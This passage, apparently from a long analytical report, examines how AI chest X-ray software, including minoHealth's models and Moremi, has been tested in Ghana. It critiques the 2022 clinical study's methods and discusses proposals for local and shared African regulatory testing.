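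The results chapter contains only the instruction "Insert here the reports of the different benchmarking runs." The only audit in the document with scores is minoHealth's own clinical study, and the annex on conflicts of interest records no declarations. The document isn't binding on regulators or developers.

### What the Global Initiative has done since

In July 2023 a permanent body, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, replaced the Focus Group, according to WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health*. WHO and the ITU run it with the World Intellectual Property Organization. Akogo attended its first meeting in Riyadh that autumn, and the initiative's *Preliminary Report of the 1st Workshop and Meeting* lists him as interim chair for radiology. Each group was supposed to deliver a work plan by 10 January 2024, but on 6 December 2023 the transition team put everything on hold until the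 three agencies had signed a formal agreement.

The radiology group seems to have dropped out after that. Six topic groups reported at the second meeting, in Singapore in March 2025, and radiology was not one of them. Akogo is not among the 151 listed participants. His August 2025 biography still described him as the group's chair, so the group may have continued elsewhere or the biography may have been out of date.

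The Initiative has also moved away from the kind of test he proposed. Its evaluation group decided to write toolkits for governments instead of testing or certifying products itself, and to consider cost, safety and effects in real clinics as well as accuracy. Considering effects in real clinics answers the objection about stored images, but providing only toolkits leaves each government to run its own tests, which will be hardest for those with the fewest radiologists.

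Two other groups are closer to Akogo's idea. The data group hopes to let hospitals keep their images on their own servers, and to pilot tests of AI models across several health systems. If the software runs where the images are stored, hospitals share less patient data and developers can't fill in the answers by hand. The malaria group, led by Rose Nakasi of Makerere University in Uganda, plans to run standard tests of malaria detectors on an existing online platform, Codabench.

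More than 700 people from 41 countries attended the third meeting, in Hangzhou in September 2026, according to WebWire's *Advancing AI for health* (2026). The organisers had invited short accounts of AI already in use and told applicants to separate observed results from projections. The Global Initiative on AI for Health's *Global call for AI for health case studies* says that publication is not endorsement. These accounts can show how a clinic made a system work, but they can't replace a test that every developer takes on the same images, because the clinics choose which stories to send in.

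### African involvement in writing the rules

Akogo has both a political and a technical reason for taking part in this work. In January 2020 he urged African health organisations to join the radiology group, saying that "Africa is usually late to the table in adopting such emerging technologies". He added that Africans were also absent when others decided how to govern these technologies.

In his article for MyJoyOnline, he says he has since contributed to Ghana's national strategies on AI and data governance, though he does not specify which parts. He also belonged to the expert group that drafted the African Union's continental AI strategy. That strategy covers regulation and ethics, but he chaired the working group on the economy of AI, so his role is only indirect evidence of his views on medical devices.

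The Singapore meeting partly supports his complaint. Sixteen of the 151 participants were listed under African countries, two of them under Ghana. The group on point-of-care diagnosis presented years of field studies in Kenya and Tanzania, but its presenter worked in Helsinki and Stockholm. People who live with a shortage of specialists may well choose different tests. For example, they might compare software with the general practitioner who would otherwise read the X-ray, as well as with a radiologist the patient will never see.

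The radiology document had too few African contributors to represent the continent. Of the 16 people named as editor or contributors, four were based in Africa, all in Ghana. Three worked for minoHealth, and the fourth, Benjamin Sarkodie, co-wrote its clinical study. Cost may partly explain the small number, because many experts in the Global Initiative pay their own way. WHO said in Singapore that it was looking for money to bring in others.

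## Testing on Ghanaian patients

No international test is in operation, so a Ghanaian hospital that wants to know how well a program reads X-rays has to rely on what developers and local researchers have published. minoHealth planned early on to test before selling. In its undated application to MIT Solve, the company said it was in a field-test phase and expected to finish testing and begin deployment within a year. Kanterian (2022), in *Entretien avec Darlington Akogo, l’expert en IA*, quotes Akogo as saying that the company was "currently completing a clinical study". He also called for "more robust global AI standards, regulations and ethics". The word "global" fits his standards proposal, in which he wanted to find out whether systems work across places, sexes and ages. He didn't ask for a compulsory test in each country in either remark, so the best evidence of what he thinks local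 testing should involve is the study he ran.

Others in Ghana have argued more directly for local testing. JBKlutse's *AI in Ghanaian Hospitals* (2026) cites a warning from Dr Emmanuel Raphael Samani that a machine trained on patients in Boston or Berlin might fail on a patient from Bolgatanga, in the far north of Ghana. Nothing on the screen would alert the doctor. The article attributes the risk of failure partly to "Ghanaian lung shapes", but anatomy is probably the smaller part of the problem. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026), a study of an X-ray reader built in Thailand, lists other causes, namely differences in machines, in how images are taken, in disease rates and in how disease is labelled. These can vary between two hospitals in the same city, so it matters which Ghanaian hospitals take part in a test.

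### The 2022 study

Akogo and colleagues tested two of the company's models on two conditions, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They picked 100 X-rays at random from three collections: 59 from Euracare, a diagnostic and heart centre in Accra, 21 from Stanford and 20 from Vietnam. They shuffled and renamed the images and gave them to four radiologists from Euracare and Korle Bu Teaching Hospital, who had 5 to 20 years' experience and worked independently. The team then ran the models, without radiologists, on 561 X-rays from Euracare. The study appeared in *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2022*, published by the ITU, which was then running the Focus Group.

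| AUC | Model 1 | Model 2 | Single radiologists | Four radiologists, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, 100 images | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.77–0.87 | 0.94 |
| Fluid around the lungs, 100 images | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.89 |
| Enlarged heart, 561 images | 0.91 | 0.98 | not tested | not tested |
| Fluid around the lungs, 561 images | 0.97 | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |

(The abstract and the results section differ by 0.01 on two of these figures. The table uses the abstract's.)

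The study is also the closest Akogo has come to carrying out Precision Evaluation, because it reports results by country and sex, though not by age. Both models did better on women's X-rays than on men's. For enlarged hearts, they scored 0.94 and 1.0 on women and 0.86 and 0.93 on men. On the Vietnamese images, Model 1 scored only 0.76 for enlarged hearts, and Model 2 scored only 0.83 for fluid.

Model 1 had a more serious weakness in its sensitivity for enlarged hearts, which was far below that of Model 2 and the radiologists even though its AUC was about 0.90. The model usually gave enlarged hearts higher scores than normal ones, but its cut-off was evidently too high to flag many of them. The company could lower the cut-off, but it would have to choose the new cut-off on one set of images and check it on another.

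### Whether the models beat the radiologists

Akogo and colleagues conclude that the best model outperformed the best radiologist by about 10% on both conditions. The printed AUCs support this, but a different model scored highest on each condition. A clinic could sensibly use Model 2 for hearts and Model 1 for fluid, but the company would need new images to test that combination fairly, because it chose the pairing after seeing the scores.

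The larger problem is that the radiologists may have answered only yes or no, while the models gave each image a graded score. Akogo and colleagues do not report which kind of answer the radiologists gave, but they describe saving each radiologist's "diagnosis" in a spreadsheet, which suggests yes or no. With yes-or-no answers, a diseased image and a healthy one often get the same answer, and the AUC counts that tie as half right. A radiologist's AUC is then the average of their sensitivity and specificity.

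A radiologist who catches 80% of enlarged hearts and clears 94% of normal ones has an AUC of 0.87, the same as the best radiologist in the study. A program that makes the same errors at its chosen cut-off but also gives graded scores would have an AUC of about 0.95, if those scores follow the usual bell-shaped curves. Most of the gap between 0.87 and 0.97 could therefore come from comparing graded scores with yes-or-no answers.

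The averaged results are consistent with this. Four yes-or-no answers average to one of five values, which is a crude graded score, and the average beat every individual radiologist on both conditions. Averaging also cancels out some individual mistakes, so the result doesn't prove that the answers were yes or no. Akogo and colleagues compare the average to several radiologists working together, but averaging doesn't give radiologists the chance to talk each other out of an error.

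The study also compares sensitivity and specificity, which avoids the problem. For fluid, at least one model beat the radiologists on each measure. But it may not have been the same model both times, since a model that reports fluid often can have high sensitivity and one that rarely reports it can have high specificity. A hospital needs to know whether a single model, at a single cut-off, beats a radiologist on both.

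The test was also easier than clinical work because every image was either healthy or showed one or both of the two conditions. Neither the models nor the radiologists had to tell fluid from pneumonia or a tumour, which radiologists are trained to do.

### Where the right answers came from

Akogo (2024) called the study an "Evaluation Against Gold Standard" on his slides. A gold standard is the best available way of finding the true diagnosis, and researchers score both people and software against it. Akogo and colleagues do not report what theirs was. For the Ghanaian images, it was most likely the hospital's original reports. If so, the study treated one radiologist's opinion as the correct diagnosis, and it may have scored a Euracare radiologist against her own earlier reading or a colleague's. An ultrasound of the heart or a CT scan of the chest would have given a diagnosis that did not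 depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray.

It is also unclear what images the company used to train the models. The Stanford and Vietnamese collections are public, and minoHealth gathered the Euracare images itself. If it trained the models on other X-rays from these sources, the study tested them on images from familiar hospitals and was not external validation. If it trained them on any of the test images, the scores are too high. The 561 images came from the same centre as the 59 and may include them.

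All the Ghanaian evidence therefore comes from one centre, which Akogo and colleagues describe as "top-tier". A district hospital in Bolgatanga may have an older machine and different patients. Such differences can affect accuracy even within one country. The Thai system's average AUC was 0.994 on unseen images from the Bangkok hospital that supplied its training data, and 0.970 on images from 13 hospitals across Thailand. Both scores are excellent, but the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose fivefold, from 0.6% to 3%.

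### How much 21 patients can show

The 561 images included 87 enlarged hearts and only 21 cases of fluid. If a model found 19 of the 21, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the result, would run from 71% to 97%. Chamveha and colleagues' Bangkok test set had 1,181 cases of fluid, and certified chest radiologists had checked every label.

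The Vietnamese scores are even less certain. If five of the 20 images showed an enlarged heart, the AUC would fall by 0.20 if the model ranked just one of those five below all 15 images without one. The score of 0.76 is therefore weak evidence of a problem with Vietnamese patients, and the scores above 0.9 on 21 American images are equally weak evidence that there is no problem with Americans. The difference between men and women could also be due to chance. Akogo and colleagues suggest that breast tissue may explain it, but only 36 of the 100 images were of women.

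They also repeated the larger test with 150 healthy images instead of 465, and the scores hardly changed. This adds little evidence, since the AUC doesn't depend on the ratio of healthy to diseased images.

The models were good at telling two conditions from healthy chests on stored X-rays, most of them from one good centre in Accra, and may have been as good as radiologists looking at the same images. These results were still a sound reason to try the software in clinics, but not to let it replace a radiologist. The slides' claim that this was "the first AI for Radiology clinical study in Africa" is doubtful. In *Realising the potential of AI for diagnostics in Africa*, Apiko and Musoni (2025) point to numerous independent African studies of CAD4TB, a program that looks for tuberculosis on X-rays, some of them well over a decade old.

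### What a trial in clinics would add

Researchers in Ghana have since used a better way to check the diagnoses. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted chest radiographs in tuberculosis screening*, Sule, Kyei and colleagues (2026) compared an AI system with a radiologist on X-rays from 1,010 adults with suspected tuberculosis, and checked both against GeneXpert, a laboratory test that detects the bacterium's DNA. Clinics would use the software on patients like these, whereas minoHealth's test set mixed clear cases with healthy people.

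A trial in Kenya found that accuracy still isn't the same as benefit. It tested software that reviews a clinician's notes, not X-rays, and covered more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Only some clinicians had the software. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported that an independent panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged their diagnoses and treatment plans to be better than the other clinicians', and that the software cost four cents per patient.

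The results from the notes were good, but the researchers also followed patients for 14 days and found no clear improvement. After statistical adjustment, the odds of treatment failure, such as death or unresolved symptoms, were 23% lower with the software, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher with the software, at 2.2% against 2.0% without it. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WNYC that such failures are too rare in primary care to give a clear answer. A conclusive trial would need about 139,000 patients.

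A trial of minoHealth's software could be much smaller if it measured something more common than death, such as whether patients with fluid around the lungs get the right treatment within a week. It would also test whether clinicians use the software and whether clinics can keep it running, which can't be tested on stored images. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an early version of the Kenyan software that gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, which busy clinicians may not do. Ghana MMA lists power cuts, unreliable internet and unaffordable subscriptions among the things that could keep Ghanaian clinics from using AI. A program that is 95% accurate but offline every afternoon may do less good than a less accurate one that runs on the clinic's own computer.

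### How minoHealth tested Moremi

The company does not appear to have published another comparison with radiologists since 2022, though its products have changed a great deal. In February 2023, Akogo told Awumah that version 1.4.1 of the X-ray reader was far better than the one launched three months earlier.

*Moremi AI*, minoHealth AI Labs' technical report on its generative model Moremi, is undated but seems to be from 2024 or soon after. It consists mainly of scores on public datasets. Moremi correctly classified 51.28% of chest X-rays as tuberculosis or normal, a task on which random guessing would score about 50%. It correctly answered 32.37% of a set of questions about radiology images.

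On 2,370 chest X-rays in eight categories, Moremi scored 50.91%, well above chance if the categories were of similar size. The company says these images came from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, but several of the categories, such as calcification and infiltration, are not CheXpert labels, so it is hard to know what the score means. Some of the worst results may also reflect faults in the tests. Moremi scored 15.9% on a set of breast-tissue images with two possible answers, where reversing every answer would have scored 84.1%. The company gives a single percentage for each image test, so readers can't tell missed disease from false alarms.

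There is even less evidence on written reports. minoHealth AI Labs rated Moremi's chest X-ray reports "Excellent" without saying who rated them or how. It printed only two examples beside a radiologist's report, a chest X-ray with fluid on both sides and a mammogram with a suspicious mass, which are too few to show how often Moremi is wrong. It acknowledged that Moremi's findings tended to be less detailed than the radiologist's.

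The company is fairly candid about these limits. It published the poor scores, let physicians edit every report, and told users to verify all of Moremi's responses. But it also called the model "production-ready", and a general practitioner with no radiologist nearby can't easily verify an X-ray reading. The version in use in 2026 may be far better, since AI models have improved quickly, but only new results could show that.

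The plan for Akogo's grant-funded radiology model was more demanding. According to Grand Challenges, it called for people to judge the model's reports and for field tests with clinicians and people from varied backgrounds. Results from those field tests would be more useful to a Ghanaian doctor than all the public benchmarks. minoHealth does not describe any of its X-ray benchmarks as Ghanaian.

### Compulsory local tests and shared review

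In June 2026, Valentine Golden Ghanem called for mandatory testing of foreign clinical models on local patient data before their deployment in Ghana, according to Citinewsroom's *The digital health vacuum*. That November, Whitehead (2026) reported an expert's similar plea for the whole continent in *‘AI Is Not There to Replace a Physician’*. *AI in Ghanaian Hospitals* argues that hospitals must trust vendors' claims because medical AI is in a regulatory "grey zone". That overlooks the Authority's 2017 guideline, which nevertheless does not appear to require that accuracy figures come from Ghanaian patients.

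Akogo's practice fits these calls, and a rule aimed only at foreign systems would also suit his company. The JBKlutse article urges readers to support minoHealth because it works with local data. But a developer's nationality is a poor guide to whether its product was tested on local patients. Moremi, for example, is Ghanaian, but its published X-ray scores are based on public collections. A rule covering both foreign and local products would protect patients better and be harder to attack as protectionism.

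The main objection is that repeating trials country by country takes time and money. Apiko and Musoni describe approval of diagnostic equipment in Africa as slow and fragmented, and say it sometimes takes up to a decade. If each of the African Union's 55 members wanted a study as large as the Ghanaian tuberculosis one, a developer would have to recruit more than 55,000 patients for one product. minoHealth replaced its X-ray reader after three months, so most of those studies would be out of date before they finished. Large foreign companies could perhaps afford this, but African start-ups could not, and small countries might get no products at all. The delay would also harm patients who have nobody to read their X-rays.

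However, a local test can use existing X-rays instead of a new trial. In *Evaluating InferVision’s Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) tested a program developed elsewhere on 1,890 X-rays from an earlier search for tuberculosis cases, for which they already had laboratory results. Ghana could build a similar set and reuse it for every new product and update, provided that developers never saw the images. If two radiologists each spent two minutes on each of 1,000 X-rays, they would need about 67 hours in total. That is a lot of time for a country with so few radiologists, but it would cost little compared with the $250 million that Ghana has announced for a national AI computing centre.

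African regulators could also share the work. In late 2024 they elected Ghana's Authority to chair a new technical committee of the African Medical Devices Forum, according to FDA Ghana's *Food and Drugs Authority*. The committee is supposed to organise joint assessments of priority devices and promote *reliance*, in which one regulator uses another's assessment instead of starting again. One tool it could use is a platform for independent tests of software that reads chest X-rays, which Apiko and Musoni say is run by FIND, a diagnostics non-profit. The arrangement is still mostly a plan, since Apiko and Musoni noted in September 2025 that the Forum had yet to issue guidance on clinical AI.

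Under shared review, a regional average can hide national differences. In the Lusaka study, 37% of patients had HIV, which is much less common in Ghana and can change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray. A good result in Zambia is therefore only partial evidence that the software will work well in Ghana. It makes sense for regulators to examine the software and its main accuracy study together once, and for each country to add a smaller check on its own stored images.

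Sharing a trial may be the only way for most African countries to find out whether patients do better. Few could run a trial of 139,000 patients alone, but spread across 55 countries it would need about 2,500 in each.
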